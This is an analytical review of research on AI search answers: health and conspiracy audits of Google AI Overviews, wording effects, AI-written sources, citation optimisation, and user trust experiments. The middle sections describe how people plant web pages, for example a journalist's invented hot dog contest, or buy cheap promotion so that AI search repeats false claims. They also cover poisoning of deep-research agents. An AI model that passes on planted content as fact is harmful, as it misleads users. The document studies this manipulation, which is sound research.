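A stricter test is to ask about the same thing in opposite words, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues did in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, published in November 2025. They chose 1,037 real questions about baby care and pregnancy from a public collection of Bing searches, covering six types such as "how to" and "when". They then wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 157 yes-or-no questions, which brought the total to 1,508. On 8 and 9 April 2025, a program entered all the questions into Google from an address in New York, without logging in.

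Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of the questions and a featured snippet for 33%. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from a single web page and displays in a box. On the 322 results pages with both, annotators found that the two disagreed 33% of the time, or 41% when they compared only the text that Google highlights.

The boxes gave opposite answers in only about six of these disagreements, or 1.8% of the pages. On 18.7% of the pages they gave different numbers. For example, one overview gave weeks or months as the time baby acne takes to clear up, and the snippet gave days to a couple of weeks. On another 11.8% they differed in other ways, such as the conditions attached to the advice. One overview's advice to pregnant women was to choose ice cream made with pasteurised milk and no raw egg, whereas the snippet's was just to treat ice cream like other sweets.

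The rare contradictions could still do harm. When the question was whether feta is unsafe in pregnancy, the overview said it can be, but the snippet listed feta among safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. When the question was whether lunch meat is safe, the overview said it is generally safe and recommended heating it, but the snippet said it is unsafe. In both cases, only the overview's answer matched the wording of the question.

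### Whether "safe" and "unsafe" changed the answer

Hu and colleagues tested whether these two examples reflected a wider pattern. For 118 of the rewritten questions, all three versions produced an overview. The neutral version might be "Can infants have juice?", and the other two would ask whether juice is safe or unsafe for infants. Annotators judged whether each of the 354 overviews mainly discussed benefits, mainly discussed harms, or balanced the two. The tone of the question had no statistically significant link to the tone of the answer (p = 0.08).

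The result does not rule out a small effect. The paper's figures work out to an association of about 0.11, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The test also pooled all the overviews instead of comparing the three answers to each question, which would have made small shifts easier to detect. The wording was also mild, with questions such as "Is juice unsafe for infants?" rather than "Why is juice unsafe for infants?", which assumes that it is.

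The wording did affect how often Google displayed overviews and featured snippets. An overview appeared for 87% of the "unsafe" questions and 76% of the "safe" ones. A featured snippet appeared for 48% of the "unsafe" questions and 25% of the neutral ones. The test of tone couldn't detect this effect because it excluded every question for which one version produced no overview.

Hu and colleagues also found that only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets contained a safeguard, meaning advice to consult a health professional. The other 89% of overviews weren't necessarily unsafe, because nobody has established which questions need such advice, and a question about when babies start eating cereal may not. Overviews included firm advice to see a professional more often for the rewritten questions about safety (13% to 21%) than for the other types (at most 9%).

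Health sites supplied 66% of the links in overviews and 67% of those in snippets, compared with 50% of the ordinary results. Among links to the most cited sites, the researchers rated 17% of those in overviews as low in credibility, mostly social media and shops, compared with 35% of those in ordinary results. The evidence is weaker for their warning that snippets rely too much on business and shopping sites, which supplied 12% of snippet links and 8% of ordinary results. The commercial service that categorized the sites had listed NHS inform, Scotland's public health information service, as "business". Without NHS inform, the shares are about 9% and 7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

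The pages' code also contained 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. These were irrelevant to the question more often than the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google therefore seems to filter some answers after the model has written them.

### Chemtrails and 15-minute cities

Conspiracy theories are a harder test because the searcher's own words can contain the false claim. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) compares two of them. The chemtrails theory, which dates from the 1990s, is that the trails behind aircraft are part of a programme to change the weather or climate. The newer theory is that 15-minute cities, an urban planning model that puts daily needs close to home, are an elite plan to monitor and control residents.

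The researchers wrote general and conspiratorial queries, guided by forums and Google Trends, and collected Google's first results page for each over a week in January 2026. The overviews for the two kinds of query differed notably, especially when a word in the query hinted at belief, as in "15 minute city segregation". Most overviews for conspiratorial queries rejected the theory, but often did little more than call it misinformation. Overviews on chemtrails rarely mentioned the theory, and 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

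One query in the study was "15 minute cities versus smart cities control". A smart city uses connected devices to manage its services, so the first part of the query asks for an ordinary comparison. The last word, "control", echoes the conspiracy theory that 15-minute cities are a plan to control residents. The overview handled the comparison sensibly, explaining that a 15-minute city can use smart technology but a smart city does not automatically become a 15-minute city. It then described control as the focus of critics' backlash, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". It did not mention that the conspiracy theory is false, so a reader who already believed it would learn that critics share the concern.

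The passage is easier to defend as a comment on smart cities, since people who don't believe in conspiracy theories also worry about sensors and cameras. A planning student could have typed the same query. The 12.5% therefore depends on how the researchers distinguished a real debate from a false one. A better answer would have acknowledged the privacy questions about smart cities and rejected the claim that 15-minute cities are a plot.

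The overviews tended to link to more commercial pages than the conventional results did, and one linked to a prominent conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon. But for conspiratorial queries, the conventional results included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

Kasianenko and colleagues attribute the difference between the two topics to guardrails. Researchers criticised Google's chemtrail results in 2015, and Google demoted the problematic pages. It has had less time to do the same for 15-minute cities. This explanation is plausible, but two conspiracy theories are too few to test it. Chemtrail claims have also been debunked for decades, which gives a model material to draw on. And 15-minute cities are a real policy with opponents, which makes the false claims harder to separate out.

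A conspiracy theory's age alone does not explain whether it gets guardrails. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Bruns and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots had weaker guardrails around old theories, such as those about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and stronger ones around theories about certain minority groups. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) summarises an earlier talk by Kasianenko on a test of chemtrails queries, in which Google's AI overviews usually did not explicitly dispute the theory. The conventional search results in that test depended more on a query's theme than on whether the query supported the theory.

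### Google's response and health answers in 2026

In response to the conspiracy study, a Google spokesperson said that overviews work like traditional search, because they "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". The spokesperson thereby all but conceded that wording matters, but added that the vast majority of overviews are accurate and that Google uses problems such as misread pages to improve its systems. The accuracy claim has some support on health, where the 40-day audit found that cited pages backed nearly all the claims. However, an overview would also pass that check if it answered a loaded question from equally loaded pages.

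*Synthetic Sources?* cites press reports from 2026 of misleading health advice in AI Overviews. In October of that year, Google confirmed that it had begun allowing ads for certain pharmaceutical products in AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026). Nothing suggests that these ads change the text of the answers, but people who ask about their health may now see drug ads alongside the advice.

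### Conventional search follows the wording too

Google's comparison with traditional search is fair. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", then asked their opinions. On all six topics, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of the phrases they had searched for. In a follow-up on caffeine, people who saw identical results under different search terms held similar opinions, so the search results had caused the difference in opinion.

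The researchers repeated the test on four of the topics with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, which had not searched the web. On nuclear energy, the gap between the two groups was 1.39 standard deviations with Google and 0.50 with ChatGPT. On gas prices it was about the same (0.54 and 0.53), and on crime it was larger with ChatGPT (0.29 and 0.53). The comparison is rough because the tests used different participants, but it gives no reason to think that AI answers are always more one-sided than a list of links. ChatGPT's answers usually acknowledged the opposing view.

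People also word their own queries, and a chat box may encourage them to include more of their opinions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and the others used a conversational system built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic.

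Each person's score was the share of their queries that favoured their existing view minus the share that went against it. The average score was 1.5 percentage points with conventional search, 15.0 with conversational search and 16.2 when the conversational system showed links. Since people typed only three or four queries each, a difference of 15 or 16 points is about half a query per person.

Despite this narrower search, attitudes hardly changed in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided. But when people rated their agreement with two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it, the ratings differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale after conversational search and by 0.8 after conventional search. People using conventional search could also be selective about which articles they opened, and they clicked on an average of 4.5 that supported their view and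 3.3 that opposed it.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted the conversational system. When it favoured the user's view, the difference in queries was 43 points, compared with 16 for the neutral system. When it opposed the user's view, the difference was 12 points, which is not reliably lower than 16. So a system that echoes the wording of one question may encourage a more one-sided next question, but a system that opposes the user's view does not necessarily make the user's queries less one-sided.

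Broader answers are a more promising remedy. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask one of two chatbots how age affects mental abilities. One chatbot gave the most relevant answer, and the other covered several perspectives in the same number of words. The broader answers led to different beliefs than the narrower ones did, and people rated the two kinds of answers as equally useful and relevant.

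### How to isolate the effect of synthesis

The Google audits compare finished answers, so they cannot show whether a shift comes from the pages retrieved or from how the model synthesizes them. To separate the two, researchers could search for "is feta safe in pregnancy" and "is feta dangerous in pregnancy" and save the pages each search returns. They would then give the model each question with each set of pages, several times to allow for random variation. The cause would be synthesis if the answer changed with the wording while the pages stayed the same, and retrieval if it changed only with the pages.

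Experiments that hold the pages constant suggest that synthesis is part of why answers follow the wording of the question. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) did this for health questions and found that models answered correctly most often when the wording favoured the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it favoured the wrong answer. Models often answered misleading questions incorrectly even when given helpful documents. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) uses a similar design, with 11,776 positively and negatively worded questions about treatments in 368 medical reviews.

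Models also follow the wording of a question when they have no web pages to draw on. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models as of December 2025 on about 13,000 claims, with wording that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. Models that reasoned before answering still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the wording was strongest. The results for the strongest wording overstate the problem for search, because few people phrase a search as a demand for an article, and a model that writes a one-sided article on request may be following an instruction.

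The user's history could have a similar effect. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), six models answered questions from fixed search results, with or without a stored memory that the user preferred a certain publisher. Over 3,000 trials, the memory raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. An audit would miss this effect if it used a fresh browser, as both Google studies of wording could.

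Only Google could swap the pages behind an AI Overview, but outsiders can check whether the cited pages change with the wording of the question. Hu and colleagues found no significant difference in the types of site that overviews cited for positive, neutral and negative questions. But two pages on the same health site can give opposite impressions, so a proper check would compare the pages themselves.

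## Planted pages and AI-written sources

The audits described so far tested AI search on the web as it was, but people also publish pages to change the answers AI search gives. In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews to name him the world's best hot-dog-eating tech journalist just by publishing an article on his personal website, according to The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026).

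### A championship that never took place

In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Lily Ray, a search consultant, told him companies were influencing AI answers with articles on their own sites. He wanted to know if it was really that easy, so he wrote an article ranking technology journalists by their results in a South Dakota hot dog contest he had made up, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the Gemini app and AI Overviews copied his text almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Claude may have been better at detecting that the page was unreliable, or its search may not have found the page yet.

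Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo tried the question later, the AI Overview stated that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions, then, after more questions, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's article. These answers don't show that either company had fixed the underlying problem, because the BBC and others had exposed the joke by then and the systems could draw on that coverage. Germain had also published an invented ranking of traffic police by hula hoop skill. When Scientific American's host searched for it during the interview, the AI Overview presented his made-up officers as real.

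A reporter at Business Insider tried to take the hot dog title by publishing an article about a later contest, but failed. Germain thinks a single new page could not displace his victory because several pages now mentioned it, including a BBC article that called it false. If his guess is right, these systems may count a debunking as support.

The demonstration shows that one planted page can be enough to influence an AI answer, but not how often this happens. Germain picked a subject that almost nobody searches for. Gizmodo lists more serious cases from his reporting, including a cannabis gummy brand that got AI to describe its products as free from side effects. AI answers about hair transplant clinics and gold-based retirement accounts drew on press releases from the companies they recommended.

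In May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI answers to its spam policy, as Ticong reports in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026). Google says this clarified rules it already enforced. Sites that break the policy can rank lower or disappear from results, according to Gizmodo. Google enforced the policy with a spam update in June, as Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* explains. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that AI Overviews have since cited fewer lists in which a company ranks itself first. When AI answers used such a list, 83% of them left out the company that wrote it. These figures come from Ray, who sells advice on AI search.

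### Why a written answer is worse than a bad link

A conventional results page would have shown that the site calling Germain the champion was Germain's own. Readers of an AI answer have to open a link, if there is one, to learn that the claim comes from a single page Germain wrote.

A results page also lets users see when a subject has no good sources. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) that users can notice an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable site. This is harder to notice in an AI-written answer, because a paragraph based on one page reads much like one based on ten.

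Search engines protect users from bad pages mainly by ranking better ones above them. This works for a question about feta in pregnancy, because health services have written about it. If nobody else has written about a subject, the planted page is the best match, and the model has nothing to compare it with. In principle, an AI answer could protect readers better than a list of links, by warning them that only one unknown website makes the claim. ChatGPT did roughly this when Gizmodo pressed it, but only after other people had written about the hoax.

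### How often planted pages get through

Guerra and colleagues published one web page on each of 56 subjects with little or no reliable coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in a neutral, excited or sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42% when it was on a site that search engines could find more easily. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited the page or used its content included a warning, so about 22% of all answers passed on planted material without a warning. Asking sceptically helped slightly at most. The experiment was large enough to rule out a halving of the odds, but not a smaller benefit.

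These rates apply to people who already know the planted term. The researchers give the example of a parent who has read about an invented supplement on a forum and asks whether it is safe. They did not test broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, where a planted page would have to compete with established pages.

Where a page is published also matters. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept and posted about it on public platforms that AI search often cites. Eight of the ten Chinese and Western products they tested cited the posts within seven days. In a separate comparison, none of the products cited articles from the researchers' self-hosted website within a week, even after 40 posts. Germain's success with a personal site is therefore not typical. His site may have had an advantage as the established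 page of a working journalist, and his subject had no competition.

Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic, and one AI search product cited the company's posts within an hour. Such promotion can therefore work at trivial cost, though one purchase isn't enough to tell how often it succeeds.

Longer AI reports are exposed to the same risk. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined systems that run many searches to write one report and found that they often depend on surprisingly few user-written pages. These pages made up 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research.

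### AI-written pages among the sources

Language models have made it easy to produce text on subjects that little has been written about. Most of this text is probably not meant to deceive, but a site that publishes thousands of unchecked articles can still spread errors. In *Synthetic Sources?* (May 2026), Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University measured how often AI search cites AI-written pages. They entered 712 real queries into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the ordinary user interfaces. The queries on politics and health came from the public collection Yang used to study news citations, and those on the environment came from users of a climate chatbot. All were in English and relevant to the United States.

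The four products cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 73% of them, and they ran that text through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-written. It classified 3,056 pages, or 16% of the pages it checked, as AI-written or probably AI-written. Measured instead against all cited pages, including those without extractable text, the share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. By topic, it was 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. The paper calls the environment the worst topic because it had the most AI-written pages, although health had the highest share.

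Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts they had generated with recent models, and it classified all 400 correctly. With only 200 human texts tested, the false alarm rate could still be about 1.5%, which would account for roughly 240 of the 3,056 flagged pages. Missed pages are a bigger problem, because the detector missed 31% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share in the audit, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 23%. That correction assumes AI wrote all 105 articles, which nobody has confirmed.

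Some of the AI-written pages came from sites whose cited pages were all AI-written. One such site was Factually, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and acknowledges on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." Other AI-written pages were on well-known sites, including 61 of the 520 Reddit pages and 35 of the 78 from The Times of India. The researchers looked for disclosures on 200 of the flagged pages and found none.

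The study did not check whether the AI-written pages were accurate. A page that a doctor drafted with ChatGPT and then corrected could be better than one that a person wrote carelessly. The findings matter more for whether sources are independent of each other. If an answer cites three pages that similar models wrote from the same material, a reader may take them for three separate confirmations.

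### What optimising a page achieves

Companies now sell "generative engine optimisation" (GEO), which means changing web pages so that AI search cites them more. The 2024 study that named the practice reported large gains. For example, adding citations to a page that ranked fifth increased its presence in answers by up to 115%.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested such methods more widely in *C-SEO Bench* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini sets of product descriptions or web texts, rewrote one text in each set, and counted how many places earlier the model cited it. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest gain, about a third of a place on average, came from adding a summary to the top of shopping pages. Adding statistics to texts on debate questions moved them back by 0.8 places. When more sellers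 used the same method, each gained less, since only one page can come first.

The 2024 study's results looked more promising mainly because it counted how many words an answer devoted to a page. A model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier.

Puerto and colleagues found that moving a shopping page to the top of the model's input, without changing its text, brought it forward by 2.8 places. They conclude that conventional search engine optimisation still works better than rewriting for AI. But they put the page there by hand, and a high Google ranking may not have the same effect. Chen and Koudas (2026) found in *What Drives AI Citations?* that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were not in Google's top 50 for any of the searches behind the answer.

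That study covers 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, collected daily from June to September 2026 through developer interfaces. The questions were about home internet in the US and specialised business software. Popular websites attract more citations for many reasons, so Chen and Koudas also compared pages on the same website. In that comparison, most of the usual advice no longer looked useful, as the results for home internet show.

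| Feature of the page | Difference in citations between websites | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Code that labels the content for machines | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences within websites is statistically significant. The features seemed to help because frequently cited websites use them more.

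Pages that more closely matched the questions people asked were cited more often. A match one standard deviation closer went with 15.5% more citations when measured on the page's best-matching paragraph, and 14.1% more when measured on its title. Page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages on the same website, while how often and how prominently ChatGPT's own searches returned a page explained 32%. Part of that link is automatic, because ChatGPT cited only pages it had retrieved. The results are associations, and they come from small models and from questions written for organisations that use the researchers' monitoring platform.

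Outside pages mattered most for companies that the model had little information about. When ChatGPT cited an independent page that named a small software vendor, the odds that its answer also named the vendor were about 40 times as high as when it cited no such page. For the large internet providers, the odds were about four times as high. Someone promoting an obscure product therefore has more to gain from a planted page than someone promoting a famous brand.

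### How weak news outlets can be rare and planted pages still work

Yang found that AI search seldom cites low-quality news outlets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of Germain's article, because Yang's quality ratings cover only news outlets. Germain's website has no rating, so an answer that repeated his claim would not have added to the count of low-quality sources. The social media posts that AI Overviews cite would not have added to it either. In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit ranked second and fourth among 5,380 sources, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

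An audit that rates well-known outlets would also miss nearly all the AI-written pages that *Synthetic Sources?* found. The 25 sites that the four products in the study cited most, such as Wikipedia and US government agencies, received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the AI-written pages. The rest came from sites that mostly appeared once or twice.

Audits of ordinary questions would also rarely encounter a planted page. Suppose one question in 1,000 is about a supplement or investment covered only by a planted page, and the page gets into 31% of the answers to those questions, as in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues. An audit of 10,000 questions would find about three affected answers, and the auditors could reasonably call the problem negligible. But people who asked about that supplement or investment would still have a nearly one in three chance of getting an affected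 answer.

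## Two experiments on trust and opinion

A planted page can mislead people only if they believe the answer built on it. Audits do not measure belief, because they collect answers without showing them to readers. Two large experiments provide some of the missing evidence. One tested what makes people trust an AI answer, and the other tested whether a one-sided answer changes their opinions.

### How Li and Aral measured trust

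Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, asked 4,927 US adults to read and rate answers to nine queries. Five were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change. The text of the answers came from the trial version of AI Overviews in January 2024, and the experiment ran in March and April of that year.

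The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six groups of about 800, and all six groups read the same words. They told one group that AI had written the text and showed it without links. They told another that AI had not written it and showed it as a featured snippet. They told the other four groups that AI had written it and showed each a different extra feature: links to sources, coloured highlighting for uncertain passages, the share of users who had found the information helpful, or Google's explanation of how the system works.

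Earlier experiments gave some people ChatGPT and others Google, so a difference in trust could have come from a difference in the answers. Li and Aral removed that problem by keeping the text constant. But their version of conventional search was a single boxed paragraph with no link, so the comparison can't show whether people trust AI answers more or less than a list of named sites.

For each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for "biased", so that a higher number always meant more trust, and averaged the five. Suppose someone gives 6 for accurate, 6 for believable, 3 for biased, 4 for complete and 6 for trustworthy. The 3 becomes a 5, and the trust score is:

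(6 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 6) / 5 = 5.4

People who gave a high score on one item tended to give high scores on the others, which suggests that the items measure the same thing. Scores on the bias item matched the others least closely, so the scale mostly reflects whether people thought an answer was true, and to a lesser extent whether they thought it was slanted. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

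### What changed people's trust

The table shows how far each group's average differed from that of the group that saw the AI text with no extra feature.

| What people saw | Trust (points out of 7) | Willingness to share (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, presented as conventional search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI text with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI text with uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
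| AI text with ratings by other users | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI text with an explanation of the system | −0.01 | +0.01 |

These effects are small. Trust scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so links raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The paper's abstract states that people trust AI search less than conventional search on average, but this result (the 0.04 in the table) failed one of the paper's own checks. The main analysis treated all 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine. Someone who trusts most things gives nine high ratings, so a few such people in one group can create a gap by chance. To check for this, Li and Aral shuffled the group assignments 500 times. A gap of at least 0.04 appeared in 27% of the shuffles, which is far too often to rule out chance.

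The other main results are harder to explain by chance. A gap as large as the effect of links on trust appeared in 3% of the shuffles, and one as large as the difference in sharing between conventional and AI text appeared in 2.4%. No shuffle produced a drop in trust as large as the one from highlighting. People were probably more reluctant to share text they believed AI had written, though there is no good evidence that they trusted it less.

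### Valid and faulty links

Li and Aral found that links raised trust equally whether or not they were valid. They tested this within the group that saw links, using seven of the nine answers. For each person, they randomly chose three of the seven and replaced one link in each with a faulty one. The faulty link was broken for five of the seven answers and led to an irrelevant page for the other two.

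Answers with a faulty link scored 0.02 points lower on trust, which could be due to chance. The margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 0.05 points, so a faulty link removed at most about half of the trust that links add.

This result is narrower than the abstract suggests, because the other links in each answer still worked. An answer with only invented links might have done worse. The evidence on irrelevant pages is also weak, because it comes from only two answers and is compatible with a drop of up to 0.14 points, more than the whole benefit of having links.

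The two remaining answers were unsuitable for this comparison because they already contained mistakes made by Google. The one about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. People still trusted this answer more when it included its links. Links made a statistically significant difference for only two other answers, those on police oversight and on jobs replaced by AI.

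People may be harder to fool when every link is wrong. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with no links, one link or five. Some participants got the top Google results for the text of the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions.

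Links raised trust, and one link raised it as much as five. But people trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. This partly conflicts with Li and Aral's result, and the difference in design could explain it. It is easier to notice a link to a recipe in an answer about the Moon than to find one bad link among several good ones.

It is less clear whether random links are better than none. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random links people had inspected and 7.73 for answers without links, a difference that could be due to chance.

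### Highlighting, ratings and explanations

The highlighting group saw statements highlighted in green if Google had found similar content on the web, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and some had only orange. Li and Aral report that highlighting lowered trust in both cases, but their figures don't support this for the answers with both colours.

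Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours, and the average effect of highlighting was −0.16. If people saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone must have lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while the two colours together had almost no effect (+0.01). If only a third of the answers had orange alone, the effect of the two colours together would still be only −0.04. The abstract goes further, stating that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. No group saw green alone, so the experiment can't show what a signal of high confidence does by itself.

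Lower trust was also not necessarily a mistake. Li and Aral marked claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence online. A careful reader would trust those claims less and keep believing the rest. The experiment doesn't show whether participants did this, because they rated each answer as a whole.

The ratings by other users, by contrast, were random and contained no information. Each answer came with a percentage of users who had supposedly found it helpful, between 65% and 95% in one version and between 5% and 35% in the other. Trust was 0.21 points lower with the low percentages than with the high ones. The average effect in the table is close to zero because the effects of the two versions cancel out. If people saw both equally often, a high percentage raised trust by about 0.12 points compared with no rating, slightly more than links did.

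Google's explanation listed the system's advantages and its limitations, including bias and misread facts. It had no effect on average, but it increased willingness to share the answers among people without a college degree and among those who had never used generative AI. Telling newcomers about a system's errors may therefore reassure them instead of making them cautious, perhaps because the explanation also describes how Google reduces those errors.

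### Who responded most

Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, more among people outside the technology industry than among those with experience in it, and more among Democrats than among Republicans. In each comparison, the group whose trust rose more also trusted AI answers less in general. Links may therefore work mainly by reassuring people who are sceptical of AI.

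Li and Aral also conclude that links influence people more if they have less experience with AI, but in their results section they report no significant difference by how often people used it. They compared many groups, so some of the other differences they found may be due to chance. The sample matched the US population fairly well by gender and ethnicity, but 58% of participants leaned Democratic and 24% leaned Republican. People aged 65 or over were 9% of the sample, compared with 22% of US adults.

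### Why this is not a test of calibration

Li and Aral found errors in two of their nine answers but did not compare people's trust in those two with their trust in the other seven. Their experiment shows that a cue can mislead people, but it does not measure how well calibrated people's trust is overall.

Even the result on faulty links does not compare true answers with false ones, because the text was the same in both versions. People who trusted both versions equally may have judged the answer itself correctly, but they were wrong to credit it with support it did not have. This would matter more in ordinary use if false answers also tend to have bad links, because links would then make people believe answers they should doubt.

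The experiment is also old for research on AI search. Almost a third of the participants had never used AI search, and people who now see AI Overviews every day may react differently to links and labels.

### Whether people prefer answers with more links

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from spring 2025. Users asked their own questions and voted on two answers without knowing which models had written them. Yang's data on news citations also came from Search Arena.

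The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that one competitor beats another from the difference in their strengths. They added features of the answers to it. For the number of cited sources, the chance that a voter prefers answer A to answer B is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + βd))

Here s is the difference in strength between the two models, and d is how far A leads B in cited sources on a normalised scale. The researchers estimated β at 0.209. If the models are equally strong and A leads by one unit, A wins about 55% of the time instead of 50%. For length, β was higher, at 0.334, so a one-unit lead gives a win rate of about 58%.

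For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (β = 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (β = 0.27). Both coefficients correspond to a win rate of about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Many of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject, or to pages that said something slightly different from the answer, so a voter would have had to read the page to notice the mismatch. Longer answers also tend to contain more citations of every kind, so part of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may be a preference for length. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Li and Aral's experiment makes it more plausible that links themselves have an effect, because they added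 links to otherwise identical text.

The kind of source made a smaller difference. Voters slightly preferred answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly disliked those that cited Wikipedia. These preferences may be reasonable. In one example, a user asked about sports news, and the losing answer cited Wikipedia while the winning one cited a news outlet with more recent information.

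Experts judge citations differently. On a similar website, researchers compare AI answers to scientific questions. *SciArena* (2025) found that they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers. After accounting for length, content and the variety of sources, it found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Greater variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

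These experts judged answers in academic fields and had access to the sources. Their results show that people do not always prefer more links, but the results are a poor guide to how someone searching for a laptop would judge an answer.

Votes like these can also affect the products, because AI companies use comparisons between answers to train and rank their models. If voters favour irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, a company that optimises for votes has little reason to remove the irrelevant ones.

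### A one-sided summary above mixed results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an answer changes people's minds, which trust ratings don't show. (The first author, Yiwei Xu, is not the Xu of the 40-day audit.) In April 2025, 2,004 US adults looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food, then answered questions about their views.

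Every page had the same mix of 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, such as a definition of raw milk. One group saw only these results. The other four groups also saw a summary of about 100 words, labelled as an AI Overview, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The benefits version for raw milk covered digestion, allergies, the immune system and nutrition, but not the harmful bacteria mentioned in the results below it.

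The researchers measured attitudes by asking people to rate the product or practice on three six-point scales: bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. The average rating was 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 after a summary of benefits and 3.05 after a summary of harms. People also reported how likely they were to consume the product and whether they supported a related policy. The next table shows how far, in standard deviations, each kind of summary moved people towards its position.

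| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intentions | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

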